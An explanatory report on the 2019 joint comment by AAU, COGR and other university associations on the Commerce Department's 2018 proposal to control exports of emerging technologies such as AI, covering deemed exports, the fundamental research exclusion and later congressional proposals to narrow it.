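# The AAU and COGR comments on the 2018 proposal to control exports of emerging technology

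## What did BIS propose in 2018, and why did universities respond?

In November 2018 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public how it should decide which new technologies to bring under export control. BIS controls exports of civilian goods and of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. It listed 14 broad fields to consider, including artificial intelligence. On 10 January 2019 five associations of American universities, colleges and medical schools responded in a joint letter, including the Association of American Universities (AAU) and the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR). The associations' members sell few goods abroad, but export controls still affect them because US law counts some conversations inside American laboratories as exports.

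### How US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department runs separate rules for weapons and other defence articles. Nearly everything made in the United States is subject to the EAR, but BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* warns against confusing this with needing a licence, which is the government's permission for a particular export. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, destination, recipient and intended use.

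Exporters classify items using the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories, each divided into five product groups. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code that describes the item and indicates the licence requirements. ECCN 5E002, for instance, covers encryption technology. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is an ECCN?*, an item that fits no entry may fall into a class called EAR99. Such items usually need no licence unless they are going to an embargoed country or a suspect buyer, or are intended for a prohibited use.

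In 2019, 0.4% of US exports by value, or $6.3 billion, needed a licence, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a report for Congress (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021). BIS approved about 85% of the applications for tangible items that year, denied about 1% and returned the rest without action. The low denial rate understates the burden, since approved licences can carry conditions and some exporters never apply because they expect a denial. A criminal violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

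Most entries on the list follow agreements with other countries. Four bodies coordinate these multilateral controls, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items. The United States can also impose controls on its own. Fergusson and colleagues point out that foreign buyers may get around these unilateral controls by buying the same thing elsewhere, in which case American firms lose the sale and the technology spreads anyway.

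### Deemed exports

The regulations cover knowledge as well as goods. In the EAR, "technology" means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export". The rule treats the release as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, even if nothing crosses a border.

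A licence is needed to share controlled technology with a foreign national if sending it to that person's home country would require one and no licence exception applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* state that the rule applies to students, scholars and visiting researchers. It does not apply to US citizens, green card holders, or refugees and others with protected status. An Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain counts as British for this purpose. BIS regulates the technology a laboratory shows the people it hires, but not the hiring itself. The agency has the rule because it considers working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor the most effective way to pass on design know-how.

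Suppose a chip company gives a university group unpublished design data for a processor on the control list, and a doctoral student in the group is a Chinese citizen on a student visa. If the company would need a licence to send the data to China, someone must get a deemed export licence before the student may see them. According to Fergusson and colleagues, Chinese nationals accounted for about 44% of the deemed export licences that BIS reviewed in 2019.

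American universities had more than 1.2 million foreign students in 2018, according to *Export Controls* (2020), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office. Few of them need a licence for their research, because the EAR leave out "fundamental research", broadly work that the researchers are free to publish. Projects that fall outside that exclusion are often done with companies. Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research* (2018) quoted Steve Eisner, Stanford's director of export compliance, as saying that Stanford, Harvard, MIT and other leading institutions refuse export-controlled work as a matter of policy, so that every student can take part whatever their citizenship. For a university with such a policy, a new entry on the control list could mean giving up industry projects in that field and the money that came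 with them. A university could instead drop the policy, but Eisner expected controlled work to deter strong foreign applicants.

### What Section 1758 requires

BIS began this process in response to the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. Section 1758 of the act requires the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies". Ambrose (2018), in *US Creating New Export Controls for ‘Emerging Technologies’*, traced the effort to Ed Royce and Eliot Engel, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Supporters of the law, and of a parallel overhaul of foreign-investment review, said openly that a main goal was to curb China's ability to acquire cutting-edge technology. The two reforms are linked because any technology BIS identifies as emerging also becomes a "critical technology"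 for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can then examine foreign stakes in firms that work on it.

Section 1758, in the text of the U.S. Code, sets up a regular process in which the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments, with other agencies as needed, identify technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States" and that existing control lists do not already cover. The section has no further definition of "emerging". The agencies must draw on public and classified information, on reviews of foreign investments, and on a committee of outside experts, now called the Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee (ETTAC). They must hold a notice and comment period, and they must take three matters into account:

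- how far other countries are developing the technology;
- what effect export controls may have on its development in the United States;
- how effective the controls would be in limiting its spread abroad.

Each of these can be a reason for restraint. A control does little good if foreign laboratories already have the technology, and it may do harm if American laboratories depend on foreign staff and partners to develop it. But the statute only requires the agencies to "take into account" the three matters, so they can still impose a control when one of them weighs against it.

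Once the agencies have identified a technology under Section 1758, the Commerce Department must control it. The department can decide how strictly, but with certain exceptions it must at least require a licence for exports to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. China is under a US arms embargo, so exporting an identified technology there would normally require a licence and, under the deemed export rule, so would releasing it to Chinese citizens in American laboratories.

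Congress also wanted other countries to adopt the controls. The State Department must propose that the relevant multilateral body control each identified technology. If that body has not done so after three years, the responsible US agency may decide whether national security warrants keeping the US control unilaterally.

### The 2018 notice

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened the process on 19 November 2018 with *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), a document of about two pages in the Federal Register. It was an "advance notice of proposed rulemaking", a preliminary step for collecting views before an agency drafts a rule, and it contained no controls, even in draft. BIS expected the process to lead to proposed rules with new ECCNs, and a Commerce spokesperson told Axios that the exercise was "largely informational" at this stage, with another round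 of comments to follow. The associations nevertheless referred to "the proposed rule" in their letter. BIS could also act sooner in some cases, because Section 1758 allows interim controls, which BIS can impose by telling a particular exporter that it needs a licence.

The 14 categories covered a great deal of applied science. Besides AI and machine learning, BIS listed:

- computing and electronics: microprocessors, advanced computing, data analytics, and quantum information and sensing;
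- biology and its interfaces: biotechnology and brain-computer interfaces;
- machines and materials: robotics, additive manufacturing (3D printing), advanced materials and hypersonics;
- systems: logistics, advanced surveillance, and positioning, navigation and timing.

These fields were already subject to the EAR, but exporters needed licences only for embargoed countries, state sponsors of terrorism, and restricted uses or users. BIS called the list "representative" and said it was looking for specific technologies within the categories. It also said it did not seek to extend its jurisdiction to fundamental research.

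The AI category had eleven sub-items:

1. neural networks and deep learning, with brain modelling, time series prediction and classification as examples;
2. evolutionary and genetic computation, which searches for solutions by imitating natural selection;
3. reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards;
4. computer vision, such as recognising objects;
5. expert systems, including those for decision support and teaching;
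6. speech and audio processing;
7. natural language processing, such as machine translation;
8. planning, including scheduling and game playing;
9. audio and video manipulation, such as voice cloning and deepfakes;
10. AI cloud technologies;
11. AI chipsets.

Some of these are general methods, others are applications, and the last two concern the computing that AI runs on. BIS had not proposed controlling the whole category, which would have covered most of what a university machine-learning group did in 2018 and much ordinary commercial software. But it had also not indicated which parts of "reinforcement learning" or "computer vision" it might control, so a university could not tell from the notice which of its projects were at risk.

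BIS asked the public seven questions. It asked how to define emerging technology, what criteria would identify the technologies that matter to national security, and where to find information about them. It asked whether other general categories deserved review, how far the technologies had developed in the United States and abroad, and how specific controls would affect American technological leadership. Finally, it asked for any other approaches, including views on how mature a technology should be before the government considers controlling it. BIS promised a separate notice on "foundational" technologies and asked whether to treat them separately from emerging ones.

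### The associations and the timetable

AAU is an association of leading research universities. COGR's members are research universities and affiliated medical centres and institutes, and it focuses on federal research rules. The other three signatories of the joint letter were the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities (APLU), the American Council on Education (ACE) and the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). In the Council on Governmental Relations' *Comment on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2019), the five say that together they represent all major research universities and medical schools in the country. They say the research community recruits students and scholars worldwide, works with colleagues abroad and licenses its results to American companies, and they argue that all of this depends on faculty and students being able to share information.

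That openness also worried security officials. GAO cites a Homeland Security official who told Congress in 2019 that adversaries were exploiting academia to obtain sensitive research, and that China, Iran and Russia were actively working to acquire controlled technology illicitly. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a narrower case for controls. He told Axios that they can help the United States keep its lead for longer where it is ahead and the technology is hard to replicate. His argument applied poorly to machine-learning methods that researchers had already published, and better to specialised hardware.

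The associations first objected to the comment period, which BIS had set at 30 days, ending 19 December. On 4 December AAU, APLU, COGR and AAMC, without ACE, sent a memorandum, the Association of American Universities' *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies ANPRM* (2018), backing an earlier request from university export control officers for at least 60 days and preferably 90. They wanted time to consult campus experts, and the deadline fell at the end of the year, when universities had other business to finish. In a letter published by the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018), industry groups also argued that 30 days was too short for so wide a range of technologies, though they acknowledged that the public would see a proposed rule before any final control.

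BIS granted part of this. On 14 December, in a second notice with the same title, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), it moved the deadline to 10 January 2019, citing requests from the public. Commenters then had 52 days in all, eight fewer than the associations' minimum, and the extra time ran through the Christmas holidays. The five associations filed on the last day.

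Many others also commented. *Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for ‘Emerging Technologies’* (Schwarber, 2019) counted over 200 responses by late January, and *What Is On The Horizon For Export Controls on “Emerging Technologies”?* (Debevoise, 2019), a law firm's review from that September, put the number at nearly 250. The Optical Society wanted BIS to suspend the rulemaking until it had held a thorough discussion with industry. Physics and optics societies warned that deemed export rules could shut Chinese researchers out of quantum computing, where few people anywhere have the skills. IBM called for new controls on a "narrow list" of technologies but objected that many of the categories included things long in use around the world. Many commenters told BIS that AI and machine learning were mature commercial technologies rather than "emerging" ones. The universities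 shared the general preference for narrow controls agreed on with allies, and attached a legal definition for BIS to adopt.

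## What did the joint letter ask BIS to do?

The associations asked BIS to add to its rules a definition of "emerging technologies" that few technologies could meet. In the six-page letter, which the Council on Governmental Relations published, they also made requests about how BIS should word new controls, which countries the controls should cover and who should advise the agency. Near the start, they welcomed the assurance on fundamental research, and they devoted most of the rest to the controls themselves.

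### The wording and reach of new controls

The associations wanted BIS to keep describing items by measurable properties, as many entries on the Commerce Control List do, and to pick out "very specific" technologies and components. The entries for microprocessors, for example, use properties such as processing speed and clock frequency, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2019), which represents American chipmakers. The associations also wanted BIS to keep the EAR's existing terms. In the EAR, "development" covers every stage before serial production. "Required" limits a control to the know-how that a sensitive item specifically needs, and largely leaves out know-how that it shares with ordinary products.

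AAU and COGR objected in particular to the phrase "capable for use with". The chipmakers objected to it too, arguing that a commercial firm cannot know what a given military system needs, and that an engineer could in theory build a system around almost any chip. At a university, the same wording might cover a general method for recognising objects in images because someone could use it in a missile.

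The associations also pointed out that BIS could limit a new control to countries of concern. If the control applied only to China, a laboratory could still share the technology with a German student without a licence. This would help only partly, because a large share of deemed export licences are for Chinese nationals. For most technologies, the associations preferred multilateral controls, which they considered more effective and fairer to American firms.

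### The proposed definition

Under the associations' text, an emerging technology would be a "specific core" technology still in development, and BIS would have to demonstrate that it was essential to national security. The technology would also have to meet all four of these conditions:

- developing a specific and identifiable weapon, intelligence-collection application or terrorist application requires it;
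- it would give the United States a specific and identifiable military or intelligence advantage;
- it is neither available nor under development in foreign countries;
- no existing multilateral control covers it.

Even then, BIS could not call the technology "emerging" if a unilateral control on it would do any one of five things:

- harm American research on the technology;
- fail to stop countries of concern from developing it themselves or getting something comparable elsewhere;
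- take effect before BIS had fully considered the impact on the US economy;
- be of a type that allies would probably not accept, or that does not fit the standards of the multilateral bodies;
- cover know-how for production, or for using items already in production.

The definition would bind only BIS. A university would check the control list as before, without having to judge whether its own work was "emerging".

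In their conclusion, the associations restated most of these tests as eight reasons not to act. They asked BIS to drop a unilateral control if commenters supplied "sufficient information" that any one of them applied. If government, industry and academic experts agreed that a control met the standards, the associations wanted BIS to impose it openly and with enough staff to handle the licences. These terms would have given the people affected by a control considerable power to stop it.

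### Reinforcement learning as a test case

The field of reinforcement learning, one of the eleven AI items in the 2018 notice, would not meet the definition because it is not a "specific" technology. If BIS narrowed the item to unpublished know-how for training military drones to fly in swarms, it could probably connect that know-how to a particular weapon, and the know-how might well give the United States a military advantage. If no multilateral control covered it, the only remaining condition would be that nobody was developing it abroad.

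That would be very hard to show. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had used reinforcement learning in AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go players in 2016 and 2017. Under the associations' condition, an early project abroad would also count as much as a finished product. Paul Scharre argues that controls can prolong an American lead, but this would not justify controls under such a test, because a lead implies that others are working on the same technology.

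BIS already had a less sweeping test. Two of its officials, Gonzalez and Koren, explain in *Emerging Technology and Foreign Technology Analysis* that the EAR treat an item as having "foreign availability" only if a non-US source can actually supply it in sufficient quantity and at comparable quality. A source does not count if its own government maintains comparable export controls. The associations said they had used existing EAR concepts where possible, but on this point they proposed a much stricter test.

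Know-how for AI chips would fail for the same reason as reinforcement learning. The Semiconductor Industry Association listed more than a dozen foreign developers, including Huawei and Cambricon in China, Graphcore in Britain and Toshiba in Japan. The definition would not cover the chips themselves, because it applies to "technology," which the EAR uses to mean information. The association said this explicitly and asked BIS to exclude goods and software from the process.

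### How far the definition follows the statute

The associations conceded that their standards "may appear to set a high bar" but called them "no more than a distillation" of the Export Control Reform Act. Some parts do come almost directly from the act. Its opening policy statement, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform*, commits the country to using export controls only after "full consideration" of their economic impact. The phrase "core technologies" comes from the same statement. In other parts, the associations treated a factor that agencies must weigh as decisive.

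| Subject | The act or the 2018 notice | The associations' definition |
|---|---|---|
| Development abroad | Agencies take it into account | Any foreign development rules a control out |
| American research | Agencies take the effect on it into account | Any harm rules a control out |
| Effectiveness | Agencies take it into account | A control must stop countries of concern from obtaining the technology |
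| Weapons use and military advantage | Either can make a technology essential | A technology needs both |
| Allies' agreement | The State Department seeks it, but a US control may continue without it | Probable refusal rules a control out |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had offered weapons and military advantage only as examples, joined by "or." The requested change to "and" would matter for logistics, one of BIS's 14 categories, because better logistics know-how could help an army a great deal without being necessary for any particular weapon.

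*The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), published by the law firm Akin Gump two months before the notice, states that Section 1758 "does not prohibit" controls on technologies under development abroad, although agencies must treat foreign development as important. The firm also thought the government faced a "high bar" in proposing a unilateral control, which is closer to the associations' view.

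The associations justified their request by arguing that Congress meant unilateral controls to be rare and to answer "specific or emergency situations". The policy statement partly supports them. In the part printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, Congress called multilateral controls "most effective" and wrote that unilateral ones "should be limited" to protecting specific American interests. It told agencies to apply controls in a way that would "avoid negatively affecting" US leadership in science and technology. It also allowed them to use their powers only to further "all of the objectives" in the statement. The chipmakers relied partly on the leadership passage to argue that BIS must ensure that new unilateral controls do not harm domestic research.

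But the objectives include preserving American military superiority, and protecting it may sometimes mean losing some research. Section 1758 also lets the United States keep a unilateral control if a multilateral body has not adopted it after three years. That provision would have little use if BIS could not impose controls that allies were likely to refuse. The definition is therefore better read as a proposal for how BIS should use its discretion than as a summary of what Congress enacted.

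### The semiconductor industry's text

The Semiconductor Industry Association filed a 31-page comment containing the same definition on the same day as the universities. The two definitions, including their notes, match word for word, except that the universities' version gives the agency's name as the "Bureau of Industry of Security". The passages on "capable for use with", on tailoring controls to countries and on distilling the statute are also nearly the same. In the last of these, the association described its standards as a distillation of the act "and related collateral implications", a qualification missing from the universities' letter. Neither filing identifies the person or organisation that drafted the definition.

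The chipmakers and the universities made some different requests. The chipmakers asked BIS to delay every new control until the relevant multilateral body had agreed to it, and to exempt regular full-time foreign employees of American companies from any new deemed export requirements. The universities did not request a similar exemption for students, although the deemed export rule was the main way a new control would affect their laboratories.

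### What others told BIS about AI and quantum technology

The universities did not mention AI or any of the other 13 categories in their letter. BIS had asked how far these technologies had developed in the United States and abroad. The answer would determine whether a technology met the universities' own condition on foreign development. Akin Gump had advised commenters to name specific foreign products and attach their brochures, because officials often lack such commercial information.

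Matheny (2019), director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre, addressed AI directly in *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*. He judged controls on software, chips and chipmaking machines separately.

Matheny thought controls on AI software would probably backfire. They would cut the export income that pays for industry research and make American laboratories less attractive to foreign researchers. He also thought they were unlikely to work, because people can easily copy or steal software and lawyers would struggle to define the mix of algorithms, model weights and datasets that make up AI. Careful researchers would share too little, and others would exploit the ambiguity. He made an exception for narrow controls on tools for censorship and mass surveillance.

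He expected controls on AI chips to encourage other countries to make their own chips. His example was Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. When US controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, China used locally designed ones instead, and the machine was the fastest in the world for two years. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. That money went to Chinese chip designers, who also gained experience.

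Matheny thought controls on chipmaking equipment looked more promising. Firms based in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made well over 90% of it. A single set of the latest lithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, cost $120 million and was too large and fragile to smuggle easily. He added that existing controls on such equipment had not led other countries to replace it with their own. At least one case casts doubt on that claim. Gonzalez and Koren report that in 2015 BIS lifted national security controls on one kind of etching machine after visits to a Chinese manufacturer and to a chip plant using a Chinese-made tool.

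The universities' definition would have excluded the know-how behind this equipment because Japanese and Dutch firms already had it. Its condition on foreign development applied equally to allies and rivals. The universities would have referred the matter to the multilateral bodies instead. There is a good argument for that, since an American control on lithography would achieve little if the Dutch kept selling.

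Sam Weiss Evans, a researcher on the governance of security risks in technology, also wanted a narrow definition, but he based it on time. Evans (2019) pointed out in *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce* that up to four years can pass between identifying a technology and getting other countries to control it. He therefore wanted BIS to define only technologies that the United States was sure to have, and other countries were sure to lack, for that long. This is more practical than the universities' condition because it depends on when foreign groups will succeed, not just on whether they are trying, although few people could give such a guarantee about AI. Evans also recommended expiry dates for new controls and wanted ETTAC to consider other ways of managing a risk before anyone drafted an export control.

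Many commenters worried that BIS would control quantum technology too early. Schwarber reports that IBM proposed a "do no harm principle" for young fields such as quantum computing, so that companies would keep their access to technology and customers. Physics and optics societies argued that most quantum technologies were too immature to control. They made an exception for quantum sensors, but considered the existing controls on those adequate. By contrast, many other commenters described AI as too mature to count as "emerging".

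### Academic seats on ETTAC

The universities also wanted to stay involved after the comment period closed. They asked BIS to appoint leading researchers and the university officials who enforce export rules on campus to ETTAC, and to invite other academics when the committee lacked expertise in a field. AAU singled out this request in its announcement of the letter, *Associations Comment on Commerce Department's Emerging Technologies ANPRM*.

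The committee first met on 19 May 2020, sixteen months after the letter, according to the minutes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee (ETTAC)* (2020). Its first chair was Andrew Puryear, a chief technology officer at the defence company Ultra, according to Ultra's *Andrew Puryear appointed Chairman of the Emerging Technology Advisory Committee* (2020).

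A March 2026 list in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee (ETTAC)* named ten committee members, six of whom held university posts. Three were computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon, Colorado Boulder and Michigan. The other three were Maryland's dean of engineering and professors of materials science at Florida and UC Irvine. The four members from outside universities worked for General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Qualcomm and Applied Materials. The universities had thus got the researchers they asked for, but the list identified none of the ten as a university export control official.

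The committee's formal duties have since moved away from the universities' main concern. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), ETTAC was to advise on how the EAR might affect research activities. The bureau's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2026), filed that August, no longer lists this duty, though it includes "academic research" among the kinds of expertise that members should have. The new charter also requires every member to hold or obtain a top-secret clearance or the Energy Department's Q clearance. In 2024, members had to be able to qualify for a Secret clearance, or a higher one if their work needed it. The new requirement exceeds the minimum in the U.S. Code, which is that at least half of the members should have clearances high enough to see the classified material. A professor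 waiting for the new clearance can take part only in unclassified work and whatever their existing clearance allows.

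## What does the fundamental research exclusion protect, and where does it stop?

The fundamental research exclusion takes most open university research outside the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already said in the 2018 notice that it did not seek jurisdiction over such research, so the universities did not have to argue for this. In their letter, they welcomed the assurance and stated how they understood it.

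COGR and the other associations wrote that, as they understood it, researchers would be free to publish academic results even in fields that BIS was considering as "emerging", provided the researchers had no prior notice of restrictions on publishing the results or on who could take part. The associations also asked BIS to preserve the core principle of NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive, that fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible.

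In summarizing the exclusion, AAU and COGR mentioned only the freedom to publish. The exclusion also lets researchers share unpublished work with foreign students and colleagues, which the deemed export rule might otherwise prevent. AAU and COGR also did not mention that the exclusion does not cover controlled code, data and equipment that a project may need.

### From the 1985 directive to the current rule

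President Reagan issued the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (NSDD-189) in September 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology for military use. Three years earlier, the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation had sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study of the problem, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. His panel found that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. NSDD-189 cited this finding and warned that the problem might grow as government, universities and industry worked together more closely.

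The directive made classification the means of controlling information from federally funded fundamental research. An agency had to decide whether to classify a project before awarding the money, and review its grants periodically afterwards. It could not restrict how researchers conducted or reported unclassified research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". That exception matters here because export controls rest on a statute. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that academics greeted the directive with relief. The article also pointed to a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum.

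Later administrations kept the policy. The National Academies cite a November 2001 letter about it from Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, and a 2008 Pentagon memorandum. The law firm Mayer Brown still described the directive as current in *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (March 2026).

Section 734.8 of the EAR applies the same idea to export control, whether or not the government pays for the research. The section dates from March 1996. An older version set separate rules for different kinds of institution and treated scientists who worked for none of them as corporate researchers. In June 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced these rules with a single test, and it had not amended the section again as of the official text of 17 August 2026. But the exclusion is a regulation, so BIS could narrow it with a new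 rule.

### The test

Under BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, technology or software is outside the EAR if it meets these conditions:

1. It comes from research in science, engineering or mathematics, including work still in progress.
2. It is the kind of research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly.
3. The researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.
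4. The researchers intend to publish it, which BIS takes to mean that they are free to do so without restriction.

The last condition depends on the researchers' freedom to publish. BIS explains in its *Deemed Exports FAQs* that research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal ever accepts it. BIS contrasts such research with proprietary research and with industrial development, design and production, whose results companies usually keep confidential.

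A sponsor or employer may still review a paper before publication without ending the exclusion, in three situations:

- the review only protects patent rights, and delays publication only temporarily;
- a sponsor only checks that the paper does not inadvertently reveal proprietary information that the sponsor supplied;
- the authors work for a federal agency or a federally funded research centre, which reviews their work under its own system.

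Government sponsors sometimes bar foreign citizens from a project or reserve the right to refuse permission to publish. Results from such a project qualify for the exclusion only after the researchers have satisfied the government's controls and are free to publish. A general reminder in a grant that export control laws apply does not count as such a control.

If the results pass the test, nobody needs a licence under the EAR to share them, whatever the recipient's nationality. This includes sharing them with organisations on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that face special licence requirements. BIS confirms in its guidance that those requirements cannot apply to a collaboration that stays within fundamental research.

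### Where the exclusion stops

The exclusion covers the results of a project, but controlled technology or software used in it stays controlled, even if the laboratory plans to publish its findings openly. Universities' freedom to work in a new field therefore depends partly on how much controlled technology or software they need from industry.

A result loses its protection and becomes subject to the EAR when a researcher, university or company decides to keep it confidential, perhaps to sell it. It qualifies for the exclusion again once all restrictions on publishing it have expired or been lifted.

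The exclusion never covers equipment, because section 734.8 applies only to technology and software. A university that builds a new sensor in an open project can publish the design, but may need a licence to send the sensor to a partner abroad. A foreign student can usually operate a controlled machine without a licence, because the deemed export rule applies to technology and source code, but the machine's confidential design or repair data may still be controlled technology.

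BIS also keeps some encryption software under the EAR after publication. Separately, it restricts the support Americans may give to foreign nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes and to certain military intelligence organisations.

The effect of these limits depends on what is on the control list, since most unlisted items need no licence. Adding items to the list would affect universities even if the exclusion stayed the same, because more of their confidential work and borrowed technology would need licences.

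### One project under three contracts

Suppose BIS had added software and know-how for training drone swarms to the control list, with a licence requirement for China. A university AI group works on the subject using reinforcement learning, and one of its doctoral students is a Chinese citizen on a student visa.

In the first version of the project, a federal grant pays for the work and places no restrictions on publication or participation. The student can write the code, attend meetings and study failed experiments without a licence, despite the new entry on the control list. The exclusion covers even details the group may never write up, because they arose during fundamental research and the group is free to publish them.

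In the second version, a drone manufacturer lends the group its confidential flight simulator, including source code covered by the new entry. The student can now see that code only under a licence or a licence exception. Alternatively, the group could keep the code from the student and let other members run the simulator. The group's findings would remain outside the EAR as long as it was free to publish them, even if the manufacturer checked the paper for accidental disclosure of its code. If the code were EAR99 instead, the student would normally need no licence, even though the code was confidential.

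In the third version, the manufacturer supplies no code but pays for the research under a contract that lets it veto any publication. Because the group has accepted a restriction for proprietary reasons, its own software and know-how become subject to the EAR, even if the manufacturer never uses its veto. They match the new entry, so the student needs a licence to work with them. The exclusion would still apply if the manufacturer had asked only for a short delay to file patents.

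A university that wants to keep such a project open therefore has to refuse the veto when it negotiates the contract. This protects the student's access, but the university may lose the sponsor.

### The case for narrowing the exclusion

Since 2023, members of Congress have argued that the exclusion helps China acquire American technology. In December 2023, Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for "new controls on fundamental research" in *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023). The full review, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), described the exclusion as close to a loophole and NSDD-189 as a solution to a 1980s problem. McCaul wanted the administration to rewrite the directive and Congress to add safeguards.

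The review cited a 2022 case in which the National Science Foundation had indirectly funded research involving a Chinese organisation on the Entity List. The grant recipient had told the foundation that this was legal because the work was fundamental research. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, argued that research should not be exempt from controls now just because it might be published later. McCaul's staff added that the government cannot judge where limits are needed if it does not know what researchers are sharing.

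Other parts of the review are less convincing. NSDD-189 covered "basic and applied research" from the start, which conflicts with the review's statement that fundamental research originally meant mainly basic research and later grew to include work on specific applications. The review's estimate that China steals more than $600 billion of American intellectual property a year is a reason to prevent theft, but it has little bearing on research that anyone may read.

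*CCP on the Quad*, published in September 2024 by the Republican staff of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the Committee on Education and the Workforce, made the fullest case. The staff found 8,829 papers from the previous decade that acknowledged Pentagon funding and had co-authors at Chinese institutions. Of these, 695 were on AI and autonomy, and more than 2,000 had co-authors in China's defence research and industrial base. The annual number had fallen since 2018, but the staff still expected more than 500 in 2024.

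These counts measure how much the researchers worked together, but not how much either country gained. The staff's more serious argument was that Chinese partners working beside researchers can pick up know-how that never appears in a paper, such as which approaches fail, how to build the apparatus and how to make a method work. The deemed export rule rests on the same concern. The first version of the drone project shows that the exclusion does protect such know-how.

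The staff also objected to a gap in the Entity List. An American company may need a licence to send certain technology to Tianjin University, which is on the list, while an American professor can work with the same university on more advanced research without one. The staff still considered NSDD-189's policy appropriate for most fields. They proposed that Congress bar federally funded researchers from any collaboration with Chinese military universities and similar organisations, and from work on sensitive technologies with the wider defence sector. After a grant ended, both bans would continue to apply to research on the same subject.

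Other proposals would restrict more of the research done in American laboratories. A bipartisan report by the House select committee recommended that research institutions obtain licences before using some export-controlled items, according to Taylor (2023, American Institute of Physics). At a House hearing, Representative Brian Mast suggested ending the exclusion for countries of concern across the whole control list (*House Panel Whips BIS Mule*, Washington Tariff & Trade Letter). Researchers would then need a licence even for work they intended to publish, so the Chinese student in the first drone project would need one too.

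### The universities' defence

The associations argue that the United States gains more from openness than it loses, because it needs openness to attract foreign talent and to produce research that companies can use. The Reagan administration had made much the same argument in NSDD-189, which treated scientific leadership as part of national security and the free exchange of ideas as necessary for that leadership.

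The five associations returned to the subject on 5 November 2020, when BIS asked about "foundational" technologies. In COGR's *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies ANPRM* (2020), they again welcomed an assurance from BIS that it would not extend its jurisdiction to fundamental research, and repeated their 2019 reading of the exclusion almost word for word. In answer to the security argument, they added that universities were taking steps against inappropriate foreign influence, but that concerns about it "do not outweigh the value of continued open research environments".

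The associations also addressed a weakness they had not covered in 2019. Foundational technologies are already widely used on campuses, so controls on them could affect the equipment and know-how that open research needs. The associations asked BIS to base such controls as far as possible on the EAR's definition of "use". That definition requires all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, so a student who learned only how to operate a machine would not receive controlled "use" technology. They also suggested that BIS restrict dangerous users and uses instead of adding whole technologies to the list.

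The argument about talent is strongest against a proposal like Mast's, which would require licences between professors and students who already work in the same laboratory. It is weaker against a ban on joint projects with Chinese military universities, because an American university can recruit Chinese students without working with those institutions. The associations' 2020 letter weighed openness against foreign influence only in general terms and did not address such joint projects.

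Some members of Congress also doubt that the universities' own precautions work. In a 2026 report on NASA's research security, the House select committee called safeguards such as disclosure forms and export control offices "largely performative", according to Ropes & Gray's *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026). The committee accused universities of often putting foreign partnerships and tuition income ahead of security.

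On 5 November 2024, COGR defended the exclusion again in its comment on new quantum controls, *Response to Interim Final Rule* (2024). It wrote that the exclusion lets universities conduct and publish research without undue administrative burden and helps train the scientific workforce. It thanked BIS for limiting the controls' effect on deemed exports, but opposed a separate deemed export licensing policy for quantum technology because it thought this would confuse the existing process. In COGR's *Bureau of Industry and Security Interim Final Rule* (2025), COGR, AAU and APLU objected to the cost of tracing foreign partners' ownership under a new rule on affiliates of listed entities, and did not invoke the exclusion.

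### Restrictions through research funding

Section 734.8 has not changed, but the government has begun to restrict open research through its grants. The Pentagon adopted several recommendations from a September 2025 investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, according to the committee's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*. One change barred fundamental research awards to companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The committee had counted about 1,400 papers involving Chinese partners between June 2023 and June 2025, just over half of them with China's defence research and industrial base.

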